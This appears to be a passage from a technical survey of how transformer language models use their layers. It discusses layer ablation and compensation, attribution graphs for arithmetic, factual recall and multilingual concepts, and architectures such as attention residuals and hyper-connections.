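Comparing models of different depths is more informative. If a 24-layer model had 24 levels of abstraction, a 48-layer model should add higher levels on top of them, but instead each layer makes a smaller change. Smaller changes are consistent with layers forming a few groups. If the 24-layer model had three levels of eight layers each, doubling the depth would give each level 16 layers. Each level would still occupy the same fraction of the network, as in Csordás and colleagues' linear maps, and the output could still combine all three. Similarity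 between layers is therefore evidence against many levels of abstraction, but not against a few distinct ones.

Liu and colleagues tested Pythia-12b on one prompt, "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". They corrupted the landmark's name so that the model failed, then restored one activation vector at a time from the original run. Restoring a vector could recover the answer in two groups of layers. The earlier group seems to retrieve information about the Space Needle, and the later group seems to extract the city. Within each group, recovery varied from layer to layer, which fits the idea that several layers jointly perform one function.

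Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, found that layers depend on one another more than the averaging account might suggest. For an earlier layer i and a later layer j, they measured

U = f_j(h + f_i(h)) − f_j(h)

which is how much layer j's contribution changes because of layer i. In the threshold example from the discussion of nonlinear blocks, f₂ outputs 0.2 when it receives f₁'s contribution and 0 when it doesn't, so U accounts for its whole output. Kim and Lim extended this to larger groups by subtracting everything that any smaller set of the layers could produce. They then divided the length of the result by the length of the last layer's actual contribution.

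In Pythia-410M, which Liu and colleagues also examined, this ratio rose during training from 0.35 to 0.62 for pairs of neighbouring layers and from 0.02 to 0.98 for groups of six. (The ratio can exceed 1.) Kim and Lim then removed the joint part from the stream. For pairs of layers in Pythia-410M, the removal multiplied perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 11.8, while removing a random vector of the same length multiplied it by 3.5. Removing the joint part had a larger effect than removing the random vector in all 35 combinations of model and group size, although in Amber-7B the difference was sometimes tiny.

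Layers can depend on one another in this way without computing new features. If one layer has already added "Seattle" to the prediction and the next adds less of it as a result, U can be large even though both layers do the same job. Kim and Lim's results therefore rule out that the layers act independently, but the layers could still be jointly refining a single estimate.

In Pythia-410M, the strongest joint computation was in a group of fairly early layers. Removing layers 5 to 8 raised perplexity from 34.7 to about 16,000, while removing layers 18 to 21 raised it to only 156. This agrees with Csordás and colleagues' finding that layers build on one another mainly in the first half. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) similarly found that skipping later layers in models trained on protein sequences had little effect on subsequent computation, especially in larger models.

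### Why a removed layer can look unimportant

Multiple-choice tests can make layers look more expendable than they are. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) compared language models before and after pruning, which removes parts of a network to make it smaller. On questions that a model had originally answered correctly both with and without a list of choices, the pruned version often failed to produce the answer itself but could still pick it from the list.

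Some tasks are also more sensitive to layer removal than others. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) found that removing just one layer could cause a sharp drop in performance on mathematics and coding, while summarisation remained largely stable. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025), removing certain single layers from Qwen3-8B, including layers 6, 23 and 35, greatly reduced its accuracy on GSM8K, in the worst cases by more than 50 percentage points. Layers 23 and 35 are in the second half of the network.

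A large drop in accuracy after a layer is removed doesn't prove that the layer performed a special reasoning step. Suppose removing it gives each token a 0.5% chance of a fatal error. One-token answers would lose little accuracy, but a 200-token solution would avoid a fatal error only about 37% of the time (0.995²⁰⁰).

Other layers can also compensate for a missing one. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter language model as it completed factual statements. They measured how much each layer contributed directly to the score of the model's chosen token, then how much that score fell when they replaced the layer's output with that layer's output on another prompt. For most layers and prompts, the score fell by less than the layer's direct contribution. Without compensation, it should normally fall by at least that much, because the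 replacement can also disrupt later layers.

In one example, removing the output of attention layer 18 caused layer 20 to contribute more. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading token, also lowered it less. If a layer contributes 3 points to a score and these changes restore 2, removing the layer lowers the score by only 1, which understates its contribution. The model was not trained with layers randomly removed, so such training doesn't explain the compensation.

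Part of the compensation arises because a transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard length before the final output step. If two components at right angles have lengths 3 and 4, the total length is 5, and rescaling it to 1 reduces the second component to 4/5 = 0.8. Without the first component, the second becomes 4/4 = 1, even though no other component has changed in response. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) estimated that this effect can make up for around 30% of an attention head's direct contribution on average.

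Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose a different explanation for much of the rest. They studied how four language models judge whether statements are true, and found one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the effect. They then moved those neurons' activations gradually from their original values towards their values on a matching statement with the opposite answer. If λ is 1 for the original value, 0 for the midpoint and −1 for the opposite value, the contribution of a later neuron or direction was roughly

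E(λ) = a + γλ

where a and γ are constants. Suppose a is 1 and γ is −2. The later neuron then contributes −1 in the intact model, 1 at the midpoint and 3 at the opposite value. Someone who tested only the intact model and one ablation might conclude that a backup had switched on. In fact the neuron was already opposing the original signal and continued to follow the same rule.

This relationship was reliable for 68 of the 81 later neurons and directions, and 52 of those had a negative γ. Straight lines fitted to three values of λ also predicted the results at intermediate values fairly well. Two standard kinds of ablation, setting an activation to zero and setting it to its average, can correspond to a different λ on every prompt, so they may give different results for the same neuron. Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far less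 than the earlier estimate for attention heads, though the models and tasks differed.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) deals with backup components that are inactive in the intact network. Removing such a backup by itself has no effect, so it can look irrelevant. The proposed method first removes a main component, then measures how much this increases the effect of removing each other component.

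## Tracing the routes behind single answers

Deleting a layer removes everything that layer adds, from simple features to abstract ones. To find out which features produced a particular answer, researchers have to follow individual features from the prompt to the output. An attribution graph is a diagram of how features affected each other and the answer for one prompt. Its points are features, and its arrows show how strong each effect was.

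### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built such graphs for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They considered single neurons too hard to interpret, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so they trained a substitute for the model's MLP layers, called a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature in the substitute reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. They trained the substitute to reproduce the original MLP outputs with few active features. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

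The substitute is only approximate. In the 18-layer model, the largest version gave the same next-token prediction as the original on half of the test prompts, which left out the easiest predictions. For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add error terms that make up the difference. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each position in the text reads from earlier positions, and the scaling factors in the normalisation steps. The output then matches the original model's exactly on that prompt, and the total input to any feature t is a simple sum:

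h_t = Σ_s a_s·w_(s→t)

Here a_s is the activation of an earlier feature s, and w_(s→t) is the strength of its connection to t. Input tokens and error terms also contribute to the sum. Each product is one arrow in the graph. Suppose a "Texas" feature with activation 2 connects to a "say Austin" feature with weight 1.5, and a "say a capital" feature with activation 1 connects to it with weight 2. The arrows then have values of 3 and 2. If "say Austin" becomes active only when the sum exceeds 4, both arrows are needed to activate it.

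A full graph can contain millions of arrows, so the researchers remove those with little influence on the answer. The smaller graph typically has a tenth as many points and explains 20% less of the behaviour. The researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

The graph describes the substitute model, so the researchers test its predictions in the original model. They usually set a group of features to the negative of its normal value, a stronger change than removing it, and measure the effect on other features and on the answer. Some agreement with the graph is automatic because the procedure holds activations in place up to a chosen layer, so changes in the model's answer are the best evidence. Across many pairs of features, the influence the graphs predicted had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. The predictions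 were much less accurate for effects many layers later.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* and got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from those successes, and even they cover only a small part of what the model does. These examples can show that a route exists, but not how common it is.

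### Adding 36 and 59

When Haiku completes "36+59=", one route computes the last digit. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a lookup feature for that pair of digits, which activates "sum ends in 5". Other routes estimate the size of the answer with varying precision. One goes from "a number near 36 plus a number near 60" to "sum near 92". The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so combining the two partial results gives the right answer. This works whenever the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum.

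Ameisen and colleagues tested the routes separately. When they suppressed the "ends in 6" features, Haiku answered 98, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9. Suppressing the "ends in 9" features gave 91, although 6 + 6 ends in 2, so the particular wrong digit may not mean much. Suppressing the last-digit features left the size route mostly intact, and the first digit stayed at 9. Suppressing the features for the inputs' approximate sizes weakened the size route but not the last-digit route. This is good evidence that the routes are largely independent.

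Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it had got 95. It wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But the graph for its answer in that conversation contained the same lookup and size features as before. The model can learn to describe the school method from text that explains addition, while training gives it a different method for doing the sum itself. Its explanation is therefore poor evidence of which routes it used.

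The size route is less precise than the last-digit route, but that does not make it more abstract. Of the 10,000 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 99, exactly 1,000 give a sum ending in 5, and only 465 give a sum between 90 and 94. If "near 92" means that range, the last-digit feature is more exact and also applies to more inputs. The two features also tolerate different changes in the inputs. "Sum ends in 5" stays active if 36 becomes 46, and "sum near 92" should barely change if 36 becomes 37. Both are abstract by Buckner's definition because they tolerate some kind of variation, and neither is clearly more abstract than the other.

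A feature can respond to specific digits almost regardless of context. Lindsey and colleagues found that the lookup feature for 6 and 9 was active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When they replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The feature responds to the same pair of digits whether they appear in a sum or are only implied by a citation.

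The last-digit and size routes therefore run in parallel without clearly differing in level, so they don't by themselves support the middle reading. Levels do differ along each route. Before a threshold, a feature that reads two numbers separately has an input of the form h(a, b) = p(a) + q(b), which means that

h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)

If the feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step. The model needs an intermediate stage, which the lookup features provide. This supports the weak reading.

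The graphs also contain some of the bypasses that the middle reading requires. The lookup feature for 6 and 9 activates the "sum ends in 5" feature and also directly raises the scores of answers ending in 5. In some arithmetic graphs, first-layer features of the "=" sign directly raise the scores of simple numbers, such as small ones and multiples of 100.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found that language models combine many partial answers in arithmetic. They studied four models, mainly Llama 3 8B, and found that about 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers were enough to produce most correct answers. Most of these neurons followed simple rules. In the problem 226 − 68, for example, one neuron responds because the result is between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the score of the correct answer, 158. Neurons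 that follow other rules also raise that score slightly. The researchers call this collection of rules a "bag of heuristics".

Some of the heuristics depend on only one of the two numbers and often pass on features for later layers to use. Others depend on both numbers and raise the scores of particular answers. When the researchers removed all the neurons for one type of heuristic, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy fell no further because other heuristics still favoured the right answer. The problems the model got wrong had more applicable heuristics on average than those it got right, but these heuristics raised the correct answer's score slightly less in total.

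Ameisen and colleagues found similar features in Haiku and mapped the connections between them. They prefer the description "graph of heuristics" because simple heuristics about the inputs feed into more complex ones about the answer. That description fits the question about levels better than a bag of rules does, because the rules in a bag could all be at the same level.

Later studies found more order in how models do arithmetic. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) identified separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds. In one test, a model was computing 347 + 231 = 578. When they replaced the activations of its units neurons with those from 261 + 512 = 773, the answer became 573. In Llama 3 8B, such replacements produced exactly the intended new answer in 51% of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. These main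 experiments excluded sums that involve carrying.

The three groups occupied the same range of layers, roughly 15 to 24, and performed the same operation on different digits. They are parallel routes at one level of abstraction, so an output can depend on all three without combining several levels.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B uses both parallel work and composition in one calculation. To work out which month is six months after August, the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. Just 28 neurons in layer 18 help compute the sum across several such tasks. They form separate clusters for repeating patterns with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Periods 2 and 5 together determine the sum's last digit. For instance, an even sum that leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5 must end in 4.

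*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides most earlier work into algorithmic and heuristic accounts, but the month example fits both. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes the mechanism as general and reliable, but as an "interacting plurality" rather than a single self-contained mechanism. The later results weaken the claim that the heuristics are unrelated, but not the finding that they jointly determine the answer.

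### Facts with more than one source

Recalling a fact can also involve several routes. Given "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the 18-layer model predicted "basketball" with 65% confidence. In its graph, the words "plays" and "sport" activate "say a sport" features, which raise the scores of basketball, football and other sports. Jordan's name activates features related to basketball, which raise the score of "basketball" and lower that of "football". Removing either the "sport" features or the "Michael Jordan" features greatly affected the answer but had less effect on the other group of features. Lindsey and colleagues found the same two routes in Haiku.

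The "Michael Jordan" and "sport" features also have direct arrows to the answer. These arrows matter more for the middle reading than the two parallel routes do. Jordan's identity helps activate the more general topic of basketball and also affects the answer directly. The topic still matters, because suppressing the basketball features had a large effect too.

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, had earlier found a similar pattern, mainly in Pythia-2.8b. For each attention head, they calculated which words its output favoured, and how much of that came from reading the subject of the prompt or the requested relation. They found four mechanisms:

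- subject heads, which favour facts about the subject, such as "Italy" and "Rome" for the Colosseum
- relation heads, which favour many possible answers of the right kind, such as the names of countries
- mixed heads, which do both
- MLP layers, which also favour many answers of the right kind

No single mechanism is enough to pick out the answer. Suppose the subject heads together add 2 points to both "Italy" and "Rome", while the relation heads together add 2 points to each of "Italy", "Spain" and "France". "Italy" then scores 4, and the other three score 2. The subject heads contribute even when their information is irrelevant. For example, one still raises the score of "basketball" when the prompt is about which country Michael Jordan is from.

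Chughtai and colleagues suggest that adding up many shallow calculations may be easier for a model than composing a few deep ones. This is a plausible alternative to the idea that late layers always build on the most abstract features. They worked with a small, hand-written set of facts and kept only prompts for which the right answer was among the model's top ten. The contributions also don't clearly come from different levels of abstraction, since a fact about the Colosseum and a list of countries are different kinds of information, but neither is obviously closer to the raw input.

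Facts that change over time provide a better test. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) gave four models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". They found that the year affects the answer by two routes. In the early and middle layers, attention carries the year to Ronaldo's name, where the model forms a representation specific to Ronaldo in 2010. From the middle layers onwards, attention also carries the year directly to the last token of the prompt.

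To separate these routes, Niwa and colleagues stopped all later tokens from reading the year, then restored access for the name, the last token or both. They measured how much each change raised the correct answer's score relative to that of a team from another year. If G_S is the gain from the name's route and G_L is the gain from the last token's, independent contributions should satisfy

G_S + G_L = G_both

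The sum was within 5% of G_both in three models and 7% below it in the fourth. Both routes helped on 73% to 82% of the prompts where at least one did. The name's route accounted for more of the gain on questions about who held an office, and the direct route for more on questions about sports teams.

This experiment nearly holds a higher-level feature fixed while changing a lower-level one. When only the last token can read the year, the representation of Ronaldo's name contains no information about the year, but the year still helps select the right team. A simple feature of the prompt therefore affects the answer without passing through the more abstract feature "Ronaldo in 2010".

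The direct signal doesn't bypass all abstract features, though. Niwa and colleagues transferred it from one year's prompt to another's, which closed 37% to 49% of the gap in scores between the two. When they held the last token's MLP outputs fixed, the same transfer closed at most 1%. Those MLP layers may use the year to compute new abstract features, which then affect the answer. The study used only one English sentence pattern, in which the year comes first. In this kind of transformer, information can't flow from later tokens to earlier ones, so the year couldn't affect the processing at the name if it came after the name.

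### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Some answers seem to require an intermediate step. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" activates the feature "Texas", and the word "capital" activates the feature "say a capital". Both of these features then activate "say Austin". When the researchers suppressed "Dallas", the "Texas" features weakened while "say a capital" stayed largely unchanged, and the model named another state's capital. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" instead, it answered "Sacramento". The answer therefore depends on an intermediate representation of the state.

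In the graph, "Texas" and "say a capital" also raise the score of "Austin" both directly and through "say Austin", and "Dallas" has arrows to "Austin" that bypass "Texas". If the arrows from "Dallas" are real, they match the middle reading well, because the city's name affects the answer both through the more abstract "Texas" and without it.

But the interventions are much better evidence for the Texas step than for the shortcut. Suppressing "Dallas" weakens both routes, so it doesn't isolate the shortcut's effect. In the California experiment, the model answered "Sacramento" even though the "Dallas" features were still present, so the shortcut couldn't override the California features at the strength the researchers used. A direct test would be to hold "Texas" at its normal value, change "Dallas" and measure the score of "Austin".

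The arrow could also be a product of the method. Since each feature in the substitute can write to many later layers, one arrow may stand for several steps in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues compared this design with one that has a separate transcoder for each layer. On a prompt about Copenhagen, the layer-by-layer version had a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in the first layer. The layer-by-layer version also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other, which the simpler graph did not show. A direct arrow from "Dallas" to "Austin" might similarly hide steps that involve Texas.

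The hand-made "Texas" group may also leave out part of what Haiku represents about Texas, and the omitted part could then look like a bypass. The largest substitute for Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, so the omitted part could be large. Single features can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no single "say 'during'" feature active on all of them.

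The Texas step is compatible with the finding by Csordás and colleagues that models did not generally use later layers for questions requiring more facts. A model that answers a one-step question in layers 5 to 20 could answer a two-step question by finding the state in layers 5 to 12 and its capital in layers 13 to 20. It would then be composing two steps without using later layers. Shortcuts would also reduce the need for extra layers.

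The two studies also examined different models, and Lindsey and colleagues chose a prompt on which their method worked. They note that earlier research found explicit two-step recall on some questions but not others. Other studies they cite found that a model can fail because it identifies the intermediate answer only after the layers that could have used it for the second step. A model that can reason in two steps therefore can't necessarily add another stage of processing for every extra step.

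### Shared concepts and particular languages

The need to combine levels is clearest when a model answers the same question in several languages. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three cases, features for "small" and for opposites activated multilingual features for "large". Other features tracked the language of the prompt and helped select the right word. A correct answer requires both, because the concept "large" doesn't determine whether the word should be "big" or "grand".

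The researchers changed each part separately. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in whichever language it was prompted in. Replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot" gave the opposite of "hot" in the right language, and changing the language features changed the language of the answer. The synonym intervention needed unnaturally strong activations, typically about four times the normal level, to change the answer. It shows that the parts can be separated, but it is weaker evidence about their normal strength.

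This resembles Clancy's example of catching a ball, in which an abstract decision lacks the detail needed to carry it out. The language features appear in the first few layers and the features for opposites in the middle ones, so the answer combines information from different depths. The difference in abstraction is less clear. A "French" feature is closer to the surface of the text than a "large" feature, but it must also activate largely regardless of what the text is about.

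The circuits were similar but not identical. Of the 27 features in the groups the researchers identified as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three pruned graphs. English seems to be a default, because the "large" features often have stronger direct connections to English words.

To test this more broadly, Lindsey and colleagues compared paragraphs with their translations. They divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. This overlap was greatest in the middle layers and low in the first and last layers, and it was higher in Haiku than in the 18-layer model. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) found a similar division in other models. Their representations of a subject and relation were largely independent of language, but the step that extracted the answer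 was language-specific.

### What fixed attention hides

The step from "small" to "large" depends partly on where attention heads read from, but an attribution graph takes those attention patterns as given. For some prompts, this leaves out the main part of the explanation. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that Haiku answered "B" because it had read the letter B, but didn't show why it read from that option instead of another.

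Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added an explanation of attention itself. A head decides how strongly to read from a position by calculating a score from the features there and the features at the position doing the reading. If these have activations b_j and a_i, the main part of the score is

Σ_i Σ_j a_i·b_j·M_ij

where M_ij measures how well the head matches feature i with feature j. Each term therefore gives the contribution of one pair of features. To make this work, Kamath and colleagues used sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders. The cost is that the arrows through MLP layers are no longer linear, so they may describe only a narrow range of inputs.

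On the French prompt, some attention heads read from "small" because of features for opposites at the reading position. Suppressing those features in the heads' attention calculation made the model predict French synonyms of "small". This supported the earlier guess that attention heads reverse the word's meaning.

Attention can also combine information at different levels of abstraction. In a passage that mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later repeats "Aunt Mary", Haiku predicts "Sue". One part of the attention score comes from matching the word "Mary" with a feature for the token after "Mary". Another part comes from matching features for the names of aunts and uncles in general. Pairing the specific word with the broader category contributes little to the score.

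The category affects the model's output, at least on a simpler prompt about "Aunt Sally". When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-and-uncle features from the attention calculation, Haiku stopped predicting "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. They had to remove the features in 3% to 10% of the model's attention heads, partly because other heads compensated. When they held the attention patterns of those other heads fixed, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

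In the multiple-choice question, the new method traced the choice to "correct answer" features on the option "1945". Shifting those features to another option changed the answer. But Kamath and colleagues could not fully explain how the model identified the correct option, because error terms obscured the inputs that came from the question.

They also asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow. Some attention heads read from "banana" when the colour fits, and others do so when it doesn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads' attention calculation was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and then compare it with "yellow", but found no clear evidence of these two steps. The same heads helped check whether 18 + 5 = 23, and again there was no clear evidence that the model first computed the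 sum.

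## Networks whose layers can choose earlier layers to read

An ordinary residual network adds every layer's output to the residual stream with a weight of 1. A later layer can respond to some directions in the stream and ignore others, but it can't separate one earlier layer's output from the rest of the sum. Some designs instead use learned weights to set how much each layer draws on each earlier one. These weights are evidence about which depths are useful together, and any improvement in performance indicates how much it helps to choose among earlier layers.

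These networks are usually compared with ordinary residual networks, which already have routes from early layers to late ones, as the path expansion shows. A gain therefore measures the value of adjusting those routes rather than the value of having them. Testing the strong reading, that a network performs worse without combining levels of abstraction, requires a comparison with a network whose late layers can't read early ones directly.

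### Earlier designs with direct links

U-Net, which Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox introduced in 2015, outlines cells in microscope images. Its first half shrinks the image step by step, which helps it recognise what is present but loses detail about where things are. Its second half enlarges the result step by step, and at each size receives the first half's activations at that size. After training on only 30 images, U-Net beat the previous best method in a competition to trace nerve cells.

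Feature pyramid networks, which Lin, Dollár and colleagues introduced in 2017, detect objects of different sizes by adding coarse late activations to finer early ones. Without the links from the early layers, average recall, roughly the share of objects the network located, was about 10 points lower. Both designs support the strong reading, but only for tasks whose output must specify exact positions. As in Clancy's example of catching a ball, an abstract feature such as "cell" doesn't contain that information.

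DenseNet, which Huang, Liu and colleagues introduced in 2017, outputs a single label. Each layer receives the separate outputs of all earlier layers in its block, rather than their sum, so it can weight them individually. In a trained DenseNet, late layers gave substantial weight to early ones in the same block, but the final classification step gave more weight to the last layers. The early features therefore seem to have contributed more to later features than directly to the choice of label.

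ELMo is a language model that Peters, Neumann and colleagues introduced in 2018. Other networks used its three layers as features and learned how much weight to give each one. On a question-answering test, the weighted mixture scored 85.2, compared with 84.7 for the top layer alone. ELMo had already finished training, so this is evidence about which of its layers help with a new task, not about how it makes its own predictions.

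### How Attention Residuals weights earlier layers

The Chinese company Moonshot AI develops the Kimi language models. Its Kimi Team (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, replaced the ordinary sum with a weighted one:

h_l = α₀v₀ + α₁v₁ + … + α_(l−1)v_(l−1)

Here v₀ is the embedding of the current token, and each later v_i is what layer i produced, counting every attention layer and every MLP as a separate layer. The weights α are positive, add up to 1 and differ from one receiving layer to the next. They come from a softmax, which turns a list of scores into proportions:

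α_i = exp(w_l · norm(v_i)) / Σ_j exp(w_l · norm(v_j))

The query w_l is a list of numbers that layer l learns in training. The function norm divides a source by the root mean square of its entries, so that a source doesn't get a high score just because its entries are large.

Suppose a layer can read three sources, each with two entries: the embedding (7, 1), the first layer's output (1, 1) and the second layer's output (2, 14). Their root mean squares are 5, 1 and 10, so the normalised sources are (1.4, 0.2), (1, 1) and (0.2, 1.4). If the query is (0, 1), the scores are 0.2, 1 and 1.4. Their exponentials are about 1.22, 2.72 and 4.06, which add up to 8, so the weights are 0.15, 0.34 and 0.51. The layer's input is then

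0.15 × (7, 1) + 0.34 × (1, 1) + 0.51 × (2, 14) ≈ (2.4, 7.6)

whereas the ordinary sum would be (10, 16). The query is the same for every token, but the sources aren't, so the weights can change from token to token.

The formula normalises the sources when it computes the scores but not when it adds them up, so a source's contribution to the input grows with its length as well as its weight. In the example, the first layer's output has more than twice the embedding's weight but contributes a vector of length 0.48, while the embedding contributes one of length 1.08.

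All the queries start at zero, so every source gets the same weight and each layer's input is the ordinary sum divided by the number of sources. Each layer normalises its input before using it, so the division makes no difference, and the network starts out computing the same thing as an ordinary residual network. The learned weights show how far training moved the network from this starting point.

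Keeping every layer's output takes a lot of memory in a large model. The Kimi Team therefore also designed a block version, which divides the layers into groups and adds up the outputs within each group in the usual way. It learns weights only for the embedding, the totals of the finished groups and the running total of the current group.

### Results from the Kimi Team's models

The largest test used a language model with 48 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for any one token. Its 54 layers form nine blocks of six, which makes ten sources, counting the embedding. The Kimi Team trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens and compared it with a model with the same design and training but ordinary residual connections.

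The model with attention residuals scored higher on 14 of 15 benchmarks and tied on the other. Its score rose from 36.9% to 44.4% on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), from 53.5% to 57.1% on a mathematics test and from 59.1% to 62.2% on a programming test. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it rose by only 1.1 points. The Kimi Team considers the larger gains on multi-step tasks consistent with later layers retrieving earlier results and building on them. However, the math test GSM8K also requires several steps of reasoning, and the model's score there rose by only 0.7 points. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so its gain amounts to about 15 answers.

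Smaller models provide more detail. At the largest of five sizes, the block version reached the loss that an ordinary model would need 1.25 times as much computation to reach. The Kimi Team also varied what each layer could read in a 32-layer model:

| Sources | Weights | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier outputs, as an ordinary sum | Equal | 1.766 |
| All earlier outputs, in an older design called DenseFormer | Learned, same for every token | 1.767 |
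| The last eight outputs and the embedding | Learned, vary by token | 1.764 |
| All earlier outputs | Learned, same for every token | 1.749 |
| Totals for groups of four layers | Learned, vary by token | 1.746 |
| All earlier outputs | Learned, vary by token | 1.737 |

The 0.029 difference between the first and last rows means that the model gave the correct next token about 3% more probability on average. Almost all of this gain disappeared when layers could read only the embedding and the last eight outputs. This comparison comes closest to testing the strong reading, because it removes direct access to most distant layers and the model does worse. The restricted model could still get the word's raw identity from the embedding, but it couldn't directly read the outputs of the layers between the embedding and the last eight. The experiment didn't measure how abstract those outputs were.

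The Kimi Team also published the learned weights of this model, averaged over many tokens. Each layer gave the most weight to the layer just before it, as one would expect if layers mostly build on or refine the outputs of recent layers. Some links were longer, such as one from layer 4 to the earliest sources. In the block version, layers 15 and 16 read from earlier blocks. The embedding received noticeable weight throughout the network, especially in the inputs to attention layers, while MLPs relied more on recent outputs.

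These weights are evidence that late layers read low-level information directly. They are weaker evidence for the middle reading, which concerns how features reach the output. The final output step has its own weights over the sources, but the published averages cover only the inputs to attention layers and MLPs. If the output step reads almost entirely from the last block, early features may still affect the output only through later ones.

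The Kimi Team compared networks with and without attention residuals across 25 combinations of width, depth and number of attention heads, using the same amount of computation for each. Attention residuals lowered the loss in all 25, by between 0.019 and 0.063, and the best network with them was deeper and narrower than the best ordinary one. This suggests that the weak use of depth that Csordás and colleagues found in ordinary models may come partly from how those models combine their layers.

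### Kimi K3 and hyper-connections

Moonshot later used attention residuals in Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters whose weights it released in July 2026. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes them as the only component change that wasn't aimed at efficiency. They add an overhead of about 4% when training the model and 2% when running it. K3 shows that the method works at this size, but the model has too many other new components for anyone to tell how much this one contributes.

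DeepSeek, another Chinese company, chose a different alternative to the ordinary stream, called hyper-connections. As Raschka explains, attention residuals select from earlier depths, while hyper-connections carry several streams forward at the same depth. If the rows of X are the streams, a layer reads a mixture of them and writes its result back in learned proportions:

h = H_pre·X

X_new = H_res·X + H_post·f(h)

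With two streams, for example, a layer could read from the first and write only to the second, leaving the first unchanged for later layers. DeepSeek's version, mHC, requires the mixing weights in each row and column of H_res to add up to about 1, which keeps the streams stable over many layers.

*Depth Memory* (González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) describes both designs as kinds of memory. Attention residuals keep a growing list with one entry per layer, so the weights identify which layer supplied the information. Hyper-connections blend all the layers' outputs into a fixed-size memory, so a stream doesn't correspond to a single depth and its weights are harder to interpret as evidence about levels of abstraction.

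*Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods in language models with 18 and 28 billion parameters. Over 12 benchmarks, the smaller model averaged 37.5% with ordinary connections, 41.7% with mHC and 41.8% with attention residuals. The larger one averaged 44.6%, 47.4% and 49.4%, respectively. To reach the same loss, an ordinary model needed 1.30 times as much computation as one with mHC and 1.35 times as much as one with attention residuals.

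Qin and colleagues also combined the two methods in a 10-billion-parameter model. mHC alone lowered the loss by 0.027, and attention residuals alone lowered it by 0.031. Together they lowered it by 0.037, less than the 0.058 expected if the gains were independent. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from something the two methods share. This can't be the ability to pick out a particular early layer, because mHC doesn't have it.

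### Variants that change what a layer reads

A layer can read either the change each earlier layer made or the running total after that layer. In *Delta Attention Residuals*, Luo, Cai and Hu (2026) argue for reading the individual changes, because neighbouring totals are so similar that a query gives them nearly equal scores. In a 28-layer model, the largest weight in the deep layers was about 0.2 with running totals and 0.6 with individual changes. With individual changes, deep layers put more than half their weight on particular early outputs, and the embedding received an unusually large share.

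A weight of 0.6 has less effect here than in the Kimi Team's design, because Luo and colleagues add the weighted mixture to the ordinary stream, while the Kimi Team replaces the stream with it. The stream already contains every source once, so a source with a weight of 0.6 counts 1.6 times and one with a weight of 0.02 counts 1.02 times. The layer therefore still receives every earlier output at nearly full strength or more, even though the weights look sharply selective.

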